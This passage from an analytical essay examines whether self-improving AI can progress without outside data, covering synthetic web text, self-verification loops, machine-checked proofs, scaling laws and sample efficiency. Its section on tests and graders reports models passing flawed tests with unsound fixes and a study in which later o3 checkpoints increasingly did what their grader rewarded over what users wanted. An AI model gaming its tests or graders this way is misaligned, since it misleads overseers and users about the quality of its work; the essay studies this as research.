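A developer who never generates synthetic data will still collect some from the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that in August 2026, after correcting for AI detectors' mistakes, about one in four web pages open to crawlers contained text that AI had written or edited. The share is rising faster each year.

If a quarter of a training set were synthetic, the extra error under Dohmatob and colleagues' formula would be about 6% of the mismatch. This is only a rough guide to the effect on a real model. People chose to publish most of the synthetic pages and may have corrected them first, which is a weak form of verification. Laboratories also filter the pages they collect, so the synthetic share of the remaining text may not be a quarter even if a quarter of the pages were synthetic.

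The filters still miss some generated nonsense. Some website owners use mazes of it to trap AI crawlers, and when *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reproduced the filtering behind FineWeb, a large public training corpus, 3% of the maze pages got through. The researchers also found one such page in the released corpus, where the language filter had rated it as English with 98.5% confidence. The 3% rate is low, but nonsense should be far easier to catch than a fluent article with a wrong date. The paper concludes that developers need to check whether content is correct, or where it came from, instead of relying on how it looks.

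Leading laboratories already hold large collections of text gathered before 2023, before AI text became common. Shumailov and colleagues think this gives early developers an advantage. But old collections can't supply new facts, so a model that must stay current still needs recent text that somebody has checked. Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophe from training on the web, because real data accumulate alongside AI text and filtering is improving. They expect models to lose some rare knowledge, but can't say how much or how fast.

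### A system that keeps its old data and checks the new

Collapse need not be permanent in a self-improving system. An archive keeps the original data intact, and if one generation is worse than the last, the developer can go back and try again. The damage lasts only if nobody notices it, so preventing lasting damage depends on measuring whether each generation has become worse.

Chance alone would also take a very long time to ruin such a system. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that in the simplest model, even without an archive, the number of generations before total collapse is proportional to the size of the dataset multiplied by a measure of its variety. With today's datasets that comes to trillions of generations, while an intelligence explosion might need dozens. But the calculation assumes that each model fits its data perfectly. Errors from the network or the training procedure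 don't shrink as the dataset grows, and they could push every generation in the same direction.

The loss of variety is a more plausible problem, and checking can make it worse. In Yi and colleagues' experiment, the verifier was more likely to reject the kinds of digit that the generator drew poorly. They also cite theoretical work in which a model trained repeatedly on the outputs people prefer ends up producing only the highest-scoring kind. An AI trained this way to do research might propose a thousand sound experiments so similar that picking the best would gain little. Developers can counter this by reserving part of the training data for rare but correct examples, if the verifier can recognise them.

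The remaining limit is the information the verifier can provide. A proof checker can keep correcting a model even after the model has become far better at mathematics than its builders. A verifier that is a copy of the model adds no outside information, so it can help only to the extent that the model is better at recognising good answers than at producing them.

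## How far automatic checks can replace outside feedback

A system that receives no new data can still work out what follows from the data it has, such as the best move in a chess position. How much it can work out depends on how well it can check its own results.

### Knowledge without new information

Information theory seems to rule out this kind of learning. Claude Shannon, who founded the field in 1948, measured information by how much it reduces uncertainty. If I(W; D) is the amount of information that data D provide about the world W, and f is any calculation on those data, then

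I(W; f(D)) ≤ I(W; D)

Calculation can preserve or lose information about the world, but it can't add any. By the same measure of information, someone who knows the rules of chess has nothing left to learn about the best move, because the rules determine it.

Shannon's measure ignores the time and computing power that calculation takes, though, and real machines need a lot of both. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) gives an example. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. The map already determined the shortest trip, so in Shannon's sense he learned nothing new about Sweden, but he had a route that nobody had before. Anyone could check its length by adding up the distances. Proving that no shorter route existed took another 14 months, and the whole computation used the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer. By June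 2003 the researchers had already shown that a better route could save at most 69 units out of 855,597, so a partial check gave them most of what they wanted to know.

The inequality still matters, because no amount of calculation on an old map will reveal that a road has closed.

### AlphaZero

*LongZero* (2026) traces learning without human data back to programs that played against themselves, such as AlphaGo Zero. Its successor, DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017), started with the rules of chess, shogi or Go but no human games. For each position, its neural network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win. A search used these estimates to explore possible continuations, and usually found a better move than the network did alone. Training then taught the network to predict the moves the search found and the actual result of the game. The improved network made the next search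 better. Within 24 hours AlphaZero was playing all three games at a superhuman level.

AlphaZero could use the rules to simulate every game exactly and determine the result correctly. The results stayed reliable as the program improved, because checkmate is defined the same way at every skill level. One game's result is a noisy measure of any single move, since a player can make a good move and blunder later, but this error is mostly random and averages out over millions of games. The program played against itself, so its opponent was always the right strength.

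Few other tasks have all these advantages. A language model usually has no automatic test, like checkmate in chess, for whether its answer to a question was right.

### Recognising good answers and producing them

A model can still judge its own answers and train on the ones it accepts. Let *r* be the share of right answers it accepts and *w* the share of wrong answers it accepts. Then

odds that an accepted answer is right = original odds × r/w

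A perfect verifier accepts no wrong answers, so *w* is zero and every accepted answer is right. If the model accepts right and wrong answers equally often, filtering doesn't raise the share of right answers. The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model recognises good answers and how well it produces them. A closed loop relies on this gap to improve.

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) measured how often two small Gemma models from Google accepted right and wrong answers. They gave each model 50 right and 50 wrong answers to logic puzzles. The model with 4 billion parameters accepted 26 of the right answers and 21 of the wrong ones, so keeping only the accepted answers raised the share of right ones from 50% to just 55%. After one round of training on its own judgements, the model was better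 at solving the puzzles, and it accepted 31 right answers and 9 wrong ones, which raised the share to 78%. The model with 1 billion parameters accepted 16 right answers and 15 wrong ones, hardly better than chance.

Training a model on answers it has judged itself may only make it more likely to give answers it already rates highly, an effect researchers call sharpening. Suppose a model answers a puzzle correctly 40% of the time and gives each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. If training pushes it towards its most common answer, it will eventually be right every time. But if its most common answer is wrong, the same training will eventually make it stop giving the right one.

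Qi and colleagues found strong signs of sharpening. Over three rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model went from solving 31.0% of puzzles on a single try to solving 44.1%. The share it solved at least once in 32 tries rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. Training had made the model more reliable on puzzles it could already sometimes solve, but had enabled it to solve few new ones.

Sharpening is more valuable than this may suggest. At the end of the experiment, the model's score with 32 tries was still about 35 points higher than with one, and a perfect judge could have closed most of that gap without teaching the model anything it couldn't already do. Sharpening can also be repeated if something expands what the model can do between rounds. AlphaZero's search did this by finding moves the network would not have chosen.

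### Self-checking compared with an answer key

Qi and colleagues' main experiment measured how much worse a model performs when it is trained on its own judgements of its work. In their puzzles, each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out who is who. Qi and colleagues trained models on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with up to eight. During training, the models normally wrote eight answers to each puzzle and judged each answer 16 times, and the training favoured accepted answers over rejected ones. In another version, the model criticised and revised an answer until it accepted it. For comparison, Qi and colleagues repeated the training with an answer key in place of the model's judgement.

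| Model | Before training | Best self-checked result | With answer key | Share of the answer key's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% | 13% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 31.0% | 42.2% | 46.6% | 72% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 47.5% | 52.8% | 53.6% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 17.3% | 19.4% | 30.6% | 16% |

(Results after one round of training.)

Larger Gemma models got much closer to the answer key, which is encouraging for self-improvement. But Alibaba's Qwen model got only 16% of the possible gain, even though it is larger than the second Gemma model. A model's ability to judge a particular kind of problem seems to matter more than its size.

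More rounds of self-checking helped, but the model still scored lower than it did with an answer key. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma model reached 44.8% when it judged its own answers to easy puzzles first and harder ones next, compared with 53.3% when it had an answer key at both stages. On the hardest puzzles, with six to eight people, self-checking raised the model's score from 10% to about 20%, and adding one round with the answer key raised it to 30%.

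In a sample of 100 answers from this model, one round of revision corrected 27 wrong answers but spoiled 12 right ones. For the smallest model, revision corrected and spoiled about the same number of answers, which helps explain why it gained so little.

However, the answer key in this experiment contains no outside knowledge. A puzzle with eight people has only 2⁸, or 256, possible solutions, so a model allowed to write and run a short program could have tested them all and marked its own work perfectly. The experiment therefore shows the drawbacks of judging answers by reading alone. A self-improving AI in a data centre would have better ways to check its work.

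Those options are harder to find for open-ended questions. Qi and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-parameter model on a broader collection that includes proofs and science questions whose answers can't be checked automatically. The model gained 1.6 points on one standard maths test and 2.9 on problems involving tables, but didn't improve on school arithmetic. Doubling the self-judged data from 20,000 to 40,000 examples added little and lowered two of the scores. The researchers suspect that the model couldn't tell sound arguments from plausible but flawed ones, but acknowledge that the training questions may also have been a poor match for the tests.

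### Models that set their own problems

Qi and colleagues supplied the puzzles. A loop that ran for long without people would also have to invent new ones, at the right level of difficulty. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, made two copies of a language model, a Challenger that writes maths problems and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each problem ten times, and the loop treats its most common answer as correct. If *p* is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, the Challenger's reward is

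1 − 2 × |p − ½|

The reward is highest when half the answers agree, so the Challenger learns to write problems that are difficult but not impossible for the Solver. It also loses reward for repeating itself. The Solver then trains only on problems where three to seven of the ten answers agreed.

Three rounds of training on self-generated problems raised the average maths score of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, from 42.6 to 49.9. Training the same model on maths problems with human-checked answers did only slightly better, averaging 50.6 on the same tests. Training on the self-generated problems first and the human-checked ones afterwards worked better than using the human-checked ones alone.

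The majority answers got less reliable as the problems got harder. Using GPT-4o, a stronger model, Huang and colleagues estimated that 79% of them were right in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. These errors are especially bad to learn from because a wrong majority answer is by definition the Solver's most common mistake on that problem, whereas random errors would partly cancel out.

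The design has a conflict that better tuning can't fully remove. The Challenger looks for problems on which the Solver's answers disagree, because the Solver can learn the most from them. But the verifier takes a majority vote of those answers, and the more they disagree, the less reliable the majority answer is.

After a fourth round, the model's score fell to 46.5, still above its starting score. Smaller models peaked earlier, the smallest (0.6 billion parameters) after one round. Wrong answers can't fully explain the declines, because the smallest model began to decline when about 71% of its majority answers were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving with 49% right. Huang and colleagues suspect that a form of model collapse is also involved. Huang told VentureBeat that declining answer quality is a fundamental problem for self-evolving models.

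When a single model played both Challenger and Solver, its majority answers were less accurate from the start, and its score fell after the first round. Huang and colleagues think a model may be overconfident about problems it wrote. The newer *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge, but this would not help if the judge had the same blind spots as the Solver.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, avoided it by running code to check answers instead of taking a vote. One model both sets the tasks and solves them. In some tasks, it sees a short program and has to work out the output from the input, or the input from the output. In others, it has to work out the program from several inputs and outputs and a short description. The model's reward for setting a task is one minus its success rate at solving that task, or zero if it never succeeds. The only example it received was a program that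 returns its input unchanged.

Getting the answers by running programs avoids the conflict in R-Zero's design. A program whose output is very hard to predict is usually no harder to run, so the answers stay reliable as the tasks get more difficult. However, every task has to be a program that gives the same result each time.

Zhao and colleagues applied this to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. Its average score on coding and maths tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems collected by people. A 3-billion-parameter model gained 5.7 points, and a 14-billion-parameter model gained 13.2. The 3-billion-parameter model levelled off on tasks like those it had practised, while the other two were still improving after 200 steps.

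When Huang and colleagues tested two self-training methods on Qwen3-4B, R-Zero, which checks answers by vote, reached an average maths score of 49.9, while Absolute Zero, which uses a perfect verifier, reached 46.4. The likely reason is that R-Zero trains on maths and Absolute Zero trains on code. At least for a few rounds, training on the tested subject with fairly reliable checks can help more than training on a related subject with perfect ones.

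The "zero" in both names refers only to the extra training. Both methods begin with models already trained on an enormous amount of human text, and some of the gains probably come from drawing out abilities those models already had. Neither experiment shows that a system could start from nothing, as AlphaZero did.

These results also help assess the claim by SII and Xinxu AI that reliable improvement requires an outside signal. The claim is plausible if a computer that runs code counts as outside, but then it hardly limits a self-improving AI, which can run as much code as its hardware allows. If "outside" means people or the physical world, Absolute Zero is a counterexample, at least over the range that Zhao and colleagues tested. Yang and colleagues' definition of self-improvement allows separate verifiers, as long as the loop runs without people once started.

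### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has the strongest verifiers outside games, and in 2026 AI used them to go well beyond what people had managed. Some discoveries need almost no checking. The Jacobian conjecture concerned functions made only of sums and products of their inputs. It held that such a function can always be reversed by another of the same kind if a certain quantity, its Jacobian determinant, is the same nonzero number everywhere. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable, and several mathematicians have confirmed it, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026). It turns three numbers, x, y and z, into three others:

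- first: (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- second: y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- third: 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The function can't be reversed, because the inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give (−1/4, 0, 0). Although the conjecture had resisted mathematicians for generations, checking this takes a few minutes with a pencil, and confirming that the determinant is constant takes some routine algebra.

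Other results need a long proof. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any combination of yes-or-no choices satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. With *n* choices there are 2ⁿ combinations. Checking a combination is easy, but finding one that works can be very hard. The hypothesis, which hundreds of papers relied on, was that the time needed to solve 3-SAT in the worst case grows at least as fast as 2 to the power *cn*, for some fixed *c* above zero.

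On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. Its model had found an algorithm for 3-SAT whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that the model found the proof on 16 October and that OpenAI checked it the next day in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the version checked in Lean has a slightly weaker time limit than the paper, but one still strong enough to refute the hypothesis. Anthropic announced a nearly identical proof within hours, also checked in Lean. Its paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human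 input.

This is strong evidence that a system can get past human knowledge without new observations. Nobody had to run an experiment or collect data, and the answer was already implicit in the definition of 3-SAT. People did contribute by posing the question about 25 years earlier, developing the mathematics in the models' training data and building Lean.

Even when Lean accepts a proof, someone has to check that it proves the right statement. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* covers a later proof by Claude, of a conjecture about how hard certain algebraic calculations are. Anthropic explains in its notes on the proof that Lean checks whether a proof establishes the statement in its formal files, but can't check whether that statement matches what the paper says in words. Comparing the two is usually much easier than checking the proof, because the statement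 is far shorter. Anthropic also ran the proof through a second, independently written checker to guard against errors in Lean itself.

A proof checker also can't tell whether a theorem is worth proving. OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October, and even if every one is correct, somebody has to work out which ones matter. Three researchers spent ten days making the proof about 3-SAT easier to read before OpenAI published it, according to Interia GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, expects AI to take over most of the solving, leaving people to verify and explain. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), he adds that this arrangement may last only until next year.

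### Tests and graders with blind spots

Most software has tests instead of proofs. Human maintainers would reject many solutions that pass those tests, as in Reed's SWE-Bench example. Tests check how the code behaves in the cases their writers thought of. Maintainers also want code that other people can read and change, and that doesn't cause problems elsewhere in the project.

Training on tests that miss some errors can still improve a model a good deal, up to a limit. Suppose a model writes a sound fix 20% of the time, an unsound fix that passes the tests another 20%, and a fix that fails the remaining 60%. If training makes all passing fixes more likely in proportion, the model will eventually pass every time, and half its fixes will be sound. Its test score will have risen from 40% to 100%, and its real success rate from 20% to 50%. More training on the same tests won't raise the real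 success rate further, because the tests reward sound and unsound passing fixes equally.

The ceiling may be much lower on hard problems, where shortcuts are often easier to find than real solutions. If 1% of the model's fixes are sound at the start and 4% are unsound but pass the checks, only a fifth of its fixes will be sound at the end. This is Goodhart's law again, and it would affect a self-improving AI most at the limit of its ability, where further progress has to come from.

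Training can also change a model's goals. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues studied versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one behavior while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader rewarded.

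A model that occasionally comes across a gap in its tests can exploit only the gaps it has found, but one that has learned to work out what its grader rewards might exploit gaps in tests it has never seen. Such a model would also be a poor judge of its successor, since it might give whatever verdict it expects its own grader to reward. The experiment covers one run of one model, so it shows that reinforcement learning can have this effect, but not how often it does.

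Even a perfect check of an answer does not check the reasoning behind it. Zhao and colleagues used a verifier as reliable as any available, but when they applied their method to a Llama model from Meta, the model occasionally produced worrying chains of thought. The reward did not discourage this as long as the answers were right.

### Where automatic checks are enough

To replace outside feedback, automatic checks must take little enough computation to run many times, and they must pass only answers that people want. Checks on games, formal proofs and the outputs of simple programs meet both conditions, as do checks on some of the work of improving AI. For example, if a model rewrites training software to run faster, a computer can time both versions and confirm that they give the same results.

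A new training method is harder to check because a model that predicts text better is not always more useful, as Lambert points out. The only reliable way to check a plan for a laboratory's research direction may be to follow it for a year. Zhang and colleagues observe that even the most advanced self-improving systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code, still depend on external benchmarks and human-designed standards.

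AI can make some tasks automatically checkable. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, working largely by itself for 11 days. As this kind of translation gets easier, more mathematics and software will have faithful checks. But it still requires an exact statement of the goal, as the Gödel machine does.

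Skills learned on checkable tasks may also carry over to tasks without good checks, which would make the line between them matter less. The evidence is mixed. Absolute Zero trained two 7-billion-parameter models only on code, yet their maths scores rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points, while models trained on coding problems collected by people gained an average of 0.65. On Qi and colleagues' logic puzzles, though, the two Absolute Zero models scored 5.1% and 8.5%, compared with 18.1% for an ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen model of the same size. The models had different starting points, so the comparison isn't fair, but it suggests that thousands of perfectly checked coding exercises don't necessarily make a model good at reasoning in general. Maths and logic also have clear right answers, so neither result is much evidence about whether practice with code would improve a model's judgement about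 which experiment to run next.

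## How much data a learner needs

Poor transfer between tasks would matter less if a system could learn each new task from a handful of examples. People can often do this, but language models in training usually can't. If AI researchers could get models to learn from as few examples as people do, many of the data shortages described so far would shrink.

### People and language models

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel estimates that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He calls this close to a millionfold difference. His total for a person is consistent with his hourly rate, since 18 years of 16-hour days come to about 105,000 hours, or 210 million words. But the ratio is 50,000 for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens and 500,000 for one trained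 on 100 trillion, and it reaches a million only at 200 trillion. The human figure is also uncertain, and *Once Upon a Time* (2025) puts it anywhere from 100 million to a billion words by age 13.

The ratio also compares learners with unequal knowledge. No adult knows as much as a language model about law, chemistry and dozens of languages, so a model that only had to match one adult might need far less text. Researchers have studied this by training models on about as much language as a child hears. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), models trained on 100 million words or fewer don't consistently reach human level on any test of grammar. *Baby Scale* (2026) used transcripts of videos recorded around children aged 6 to 36 months. As the data grew, its models improved acceptably on grammar but did less well on meaning and knowledge of the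 world. Models therefore need more language than children do even to learn what children know, but these experiments don't show that the gap is anywhere near 50,000-fold.

*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) reports that children learn words faster as they gain experience, while language models don't, even when trained on speech addressed to children.

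Patel's other main example is driving, which a teenager learns in about 20 hours. He grants that this builds on 16 years of experience in the physical world, but says that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay that attributes most of the gap to ordinary causes, reports about 200 million autonomous miles for Waymo and 10 billion supervised miles for Tesla. At 30 miles an hour, driving Waymo's miles would take about 70 times as many hours as a 16-year-old has been awake, and driving Tesla's would take about 3,600 times as many. Miles driven are only a rough guide to training data, but on this measure Patel's range fits Tesla and is too high for Waymo.

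Steven Byrnes, in a reply to the essay, proposes a fairer test in which a general learning algorithm spends the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then gets 30 hours of practice in a car. He says no known algorithm would then drive as well as a person, because otherwise some company would already have taken that much easier route. The essay's author puts the chance at 60% that a greatly enlarged version of an existing method could do it with about two years of varied driving experience. Byrnes's argument is good evidence that current methods lack something, but it doesn't show how much.

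Patel argues that the genome is too small for evolution to have given people the equivalent of pretraining before birth. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, but 3 billion base pairs at two bits each come to only 0.75 gigabytes. The smaller figure strengthens his point, since the parameters of a leading model fill terabytes. Genes can't list the strength of each connection in the brain, but they can specify how the brain learns and what it finds rewarding, because a learning algorithm takes up very little space. If evolution supplied these, AI researchers could hope to discover them too.

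Another objection is that Patel counts only words. When he includes everything a person sees and hears, he puts the human total at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which would reduce the gap to between 100 and 10,000 times. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* suggests that this sensory data may equal or exceed a leading model's training data. But Byrnes estimates, from memory, that over 99% of sensory data is visual, and people blind from birth are just as intelligent as anyone else. The amount of sensory data therefore can't explain much, though some contact with the physical world may still be essential.

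Neither objection explains why models need so much data after pretraining. Patel observes that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, whereas developers pay hundreds of experts to produce examples of each new professional skill. The essay points out that a pretrained model can often use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation once. Both observations are right, because models learn quickly from material in their context, but lasting changes to their parameters take far more examples. Continual learning would have to make lasting changes as quickly as models now learn from context.

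### What a larger model would save

The brain's size might also explain some of the gap, because larger models need less data to reach the same level. Patel counts about 100 trillion synapses in a human brain and guesses that leading models have about 5 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The brain is about 20 times larger if each synapse counts as one parameter, which is a crude comparison.

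The usual way to estimate the saving is a formula from 2022, known as the Chinchilla scaling law after the model that its developers built with it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts new text. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the losses due to limited model size and limited data. Researchers estimate A, B, α and β from experiments.

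The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. The best way to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger model and more data satisfies

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

so the model term is β/α times as large as the data term. With infinitely many parameters, the model term would disappear. The data term could then grow by a factor of 1 + β/α without raising the total loss, which means that the amount of data could fall by a factor of

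(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the 2022 exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this reduction in data is a factor of 1.82 to the power 3.57, or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. A model 20 times larger, like the brain in his comparison, would need about 4.5 times less data. Both reductions are far too small to close a 50,000-fold gap.

The 2022 exponents were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of points in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, change the formula itself. They add the model and data terms, raise the sum to a power between about 0.3 and 0.45 in their main experiments, and then add E. The new formula makes the value of extra data depend on the size of the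 model, and it better predicts the results of training runs with a lopsided ratio of data to model size. The extra power changes the exponents but not the calculation above, because two models with the same loss still have the same sum inside the brackets.

| Estimate | α | β | Reduction in data with unlimited parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
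| Videau and colleagues, first set of runs | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
| Videau and colleagues, second set of runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

Patel's conclusion holds under all of these changes, but it assumes a model with the best balance of size and data. Many models are much smaller than that balance calls for, because small models need less computing to run. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) reports that the median model with 1 to 10 billion parameters trains on 1,040 tokens per parameter, while the corrected formula recommends about 20. For a model with 5 billion parameters and 5.2 trillion tokens, the corrected formula implies that unlimited parameters would cut the data needed about a hundredfold, to 52 billion tokens. That is still 260 times what Patel thinks a person hears and reads. He guesses that the largest models have 5 trillion parameters and train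 on 100 trillion tokens. If he is right, they train on 20 tokens per parameter, so the smaller saving applies to them.

The formula is least reliable for models that, like brains, have very little data for their size. A person with 100 trillion synapses and 200 million words has one word for every 500,000 synapses. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fitted badly for the five models with the least data, which had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. The formula also describes only one way of training, in which a model usually reads each piece of text once. Different training could change the constants or the whole curve, so the calculation limits what size alone can achieve, but not what a better algorithm could do.

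### Learning more from the same text

Until recently, developers had little reason to use data sparingly, because new text was plentiful and training on it was a better use of computing than repeating old text. That has begun to change. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) note in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing used for pretraining has been growing fourfold a year. They asked how well a model could do with unlimited computing but only 200 million tokens, about as many as Patel thinks a person takes in by adulthood.

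In ordinary training, models with too many parameters or too many passes over the data began to memorise the text and got worse at predicting anything else. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Raising weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, to as much as 30 times its usual level fixed this, and larger models did better again, as the scaling law assumes. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions helped even more, since each had learned different patterns. Kim and colleagues estimate that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much data to match the best combination of these methods.

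They also took a model that had finished pretraining and taught it more mathematics. Repetition and averaging got better results from 4 billion tokens than the standard method got from 73 billion. This is closer to what continual learning requires, but it is still a separate round of training, and an employee learning a new job has far fewer than 4 billion tokens to learn from.

In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) went further with 100 million tokens. They saved many versions of a model during training, and trained each new version partly to match the predictions of the one before. They then combined the versions, giving more weight to those that improved the group's predictions on text held back for this purpose. After 960 passes over the data, the group matched a standard model trained on about 12.9 times as much text. Learning from a predecessor didn't cause model collapse here,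 probably because every version also trained on the original text and learned from the predecessor's full list of probabilities instead of a sample of its writing.

A 12.9-fold gain is more than the scaling law predicts from increasing size alone when a model starts with the best balance of size and data, but it would only cut a gap of 50,000 to 500,000 times to about 4,000 to 40,000 times. Such gains may also be hard to extend. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models with up to 600 million parameters on repeated and paraphrased text, and found that each further repetition or paraphrase helped less until the benefit levelled off. All of these experiments used small models or small datasets, so multiplying their gains together would not give a reliable estimate for frontier models.

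A model can learn faster if it first trains on data that contain no facts about the world. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes experiments from 2026 in which a model first trained on patterns produced by random rules on a grid. To predict the next part of a pattern, the model had to infer the rule. Training on about 160 million tokens of these patterns made later training on text, mathematics or code 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast, and helped more than training on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary web text. In Benthall's terms, the patterns gave the model a better prior. The researchers still needed real text to find out that the prior was better, but only enough for a test.

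### What success and failure teach

Reinforcement learning has a shortage of its own. When an environment reports only whether an attempt succeeded, the report contains at most one bit of information. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, the average is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Reading a four-digit code off a piece of paper provides log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3, bits of information. Guessing the code once and hearing "right" or "wrong" provides about 0.0015 bits on average, because the answer is almost certain to be "wrong".

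| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Attempts per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 88 |

An attempt at a programming task might be 10,000 tokens long. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that pretraining provides up to 16 bits per token at the beginning and about 3 for most of the run. At about 3 bits per token, reading 10,000 tokens would provide about 30,000 bits, while an attempt of the same length provides at most one bit. Generating the attempt also takes more computing, since the model has to write it one token at a time.

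Yet reinforcement learning works well. Beren Millidge tries to explain this in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), which he labels speculative. He notes that a model can improve a good deal in ten training steps. If each step scored 1,000 attempts, ten steps would provide at most 10,000 bits, about as much as pretraining gets from five pages of text. He suggests that most of the bits from pretraining concern details unrelated to the task, such as which of two synonyms a writer chose, while every bit from reinforcement learning concerns whether an attempt succeeded. As evidence, he points out that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts word by word works less well than reinforcement learning, though it provides many more bits.

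This also explains why reinforcement learning has to start from a strong model. A few thousand bits of well-targeted information can adjust abilities that a model already has, but they can't teach it a language. A model almost never succeeds at a task far beyond its abilities, so it learns almost nothing from trying. A self-improving AI that depended on reinforcement learning would progress quickly on tasks near the limit of its current abilities and very little on much harder ones.

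Developers can get more information from each attempt by choosing tasks that the model solves about half the time. R-Zero's Challenger learns to write tasks of roughly this difficulty. Developers can also score the individual steps of an attempt, as Forethought expects them to.

A third way is for the system to learn what its actions lead to as well as whether they succeed. A person whose company fails learns much more than the single bit that it failed. In model-based reinforcement learning, the system learns to predict what will happen next, so every moment of experience provides information, and it can then practise inside its own predictions. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes two examples. EfficientZero V2 (2024) played each of a set of Atari games for about two hours and reached a median score of 1.29 times the human baseline, though it did badly at games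 with long stretches between rewards. Dreamer 4 (2025) learned from 2,500 hours of recorded Minecraft play and practised only inside its own predictions. It was the first program to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without playing the actual game during training, and it outperformed earlier methods that had used 100 times as much data.

Byrnes argues that comparisons with people should include imagined practice. If a chess program needs a hundred real games and 40 million imaginary ones, the 40 million count too, because a person has no time to imagine that many. But when data is scarce, the goal is to use computation in place of real experience. This works as long as the system's predictions are accurate, and errors in them would mislead it just as a bad verifier would.

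No developer has shown that this works for everything a language model does. The essay predicts that continual learning in areas that are hard to simulate will require both a general model of the world and a way to compress recent experience into an AI system's parameters. Such a system might learn from few real events, but it would do far more computation on each one. That would ease a shortage of data but increase demand for chips, whose supply is roughly fixed during a software intelligence explosion.

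### Inventing a better learner in a data centre

An AI company can tolerate inefficient learning when data are plentiful, because every copy of a model can use what the model learned once. For jobs with few examples, it would need a model that learns much more efficiently. Forethought and Reed disagree about whether automated researchers could invent such a model by working only inside the data centre, and this is probably their most important disagreement.

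Forethought argues that people confuse how well a trained network transfers to new tasks with how well its learning algorithm does. A network trained to play chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both. Researchers developed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and controlling robots. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savanna, yet people use it to learn string theory. If automated researchers developed a learning algorithm on digital tasks, it would therefore probably work for factory tasks too, even if the network they had trained so far couldn't do them.

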